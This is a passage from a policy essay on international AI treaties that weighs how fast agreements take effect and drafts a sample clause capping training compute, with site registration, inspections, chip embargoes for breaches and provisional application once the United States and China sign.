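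The table makes treaties look better than it should in one respect, because a limit on training has to apply before the dangerous run begins, which may be a year or more before anyone recognises the result. Tobacco's advantage also disappears if its parties' grace periods are included, although a ceiling on training could apply on the first day. On the other hand, the table assumes a constant yearly chance only for convenience. If the danger depends on a few breakthroughs that are still far off, a slow treaty has better odds than the table shows.

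States can pursue both a broad framework and a narrow agreement on training. The 1986 notification convention was in force six months after the accident that prompted it. Even on the early view, an agreement that quick would have an 84 percent chance of being in time, though states managed such speed only for a duty to report. A drafter who is unsure about the forecasts should start both agreements in the same month, without making either wait for the other.

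### Rewriting one sentence

At Bridgetown, Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework on AI "risk management" within a year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He wanted it to be "globally inclusive" and "principles-based", with credible oversight from an independent body. This request is loose enough that a government could meet it by publishing guidance and appointing a committee to review it.

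To turn the request into a rule, a drafter has to replace "risk management" with an act an inspector can recognise, and "oversight" with a right of entry and a consequence for breaking the rule. The clause below does this using the limits Scher and colleagues propose. The numbers are placeholders.

> 1. No Party shall use, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction or control to use, more than 10^24 FLOP to train an AI model, or more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Operations count at any numerical precision. The ban applies to companies, armed forces and government laboratories, and each Party shall make breaches a crime.
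>
> 2. Each Party shall register every site with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The Inspectorate shall continuously monitor any site that could reach either limit within 30 days, and shall visit the other registered sites every month. It may enter any other place on 24 hours' notice.
>
> 3. If the Inspectorate finds a breach, the Party responsible shall switch off the site within 24 hours. The other Parties shall not supply it with AI chips or chip-making equipment for at least two years. The finding stands unless every other Party votes to reject it.
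>
> 4. This Article applies provisionally from the thirtieth day after both the United States and China have signed it. Any other state may join from that day.

The ban defines the prohibited activity in terms that an official can check against a computing record. It covers armed forces, which the Council of Europe convention leaves out, and counts computation at every numerical precision, which Miotti's draft does not. The last paragraph requires signatures from the two countries whose developers matter most, and provisional application binds them before ratification. This is as close as a treaty can come to meeting Guterres's deadline, because a calendar date has no effect until countries sign.

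Inspectors have to arrive before a cheater can finish, as in nuclear safeguards. At the speed assumed for the 16 chips in a private building, about 100 H100s could reach the lower limit in 30 days, so sites of that size need continuous monitoring. A site with 17 chips would take more than five months, so monthly visits would normally catch the cheating.

The rule on findings removes the veto that the superintelligence agreement gives each leading power. The accused party cannot vote, and the Inspectorate's finding stands if at least one other party supports it.

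The penalty is the weakest part, because an embargo on the United States would need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to take part. A drafter could add those three suppliers to the list of required participants, but that would add three possible vetoes. The clause also needs a way to lower its numbers as algorithms improve, and a separate duty to test existing models.

Guterres's "globally inclusive" remains as the right of any state to join, and his "principles-based" can go into the preamble. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to accept anything like the rest. But a diplomat could show them the clause and ask which paragraph they refused. If the Americans objected only to an inspectorate inside the UN, the drafters could put it somewhere else. If the Americans objected to the ceiling, no choice of institution would help, and it would be better to learn that in 2027 than after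 seven years of talks.
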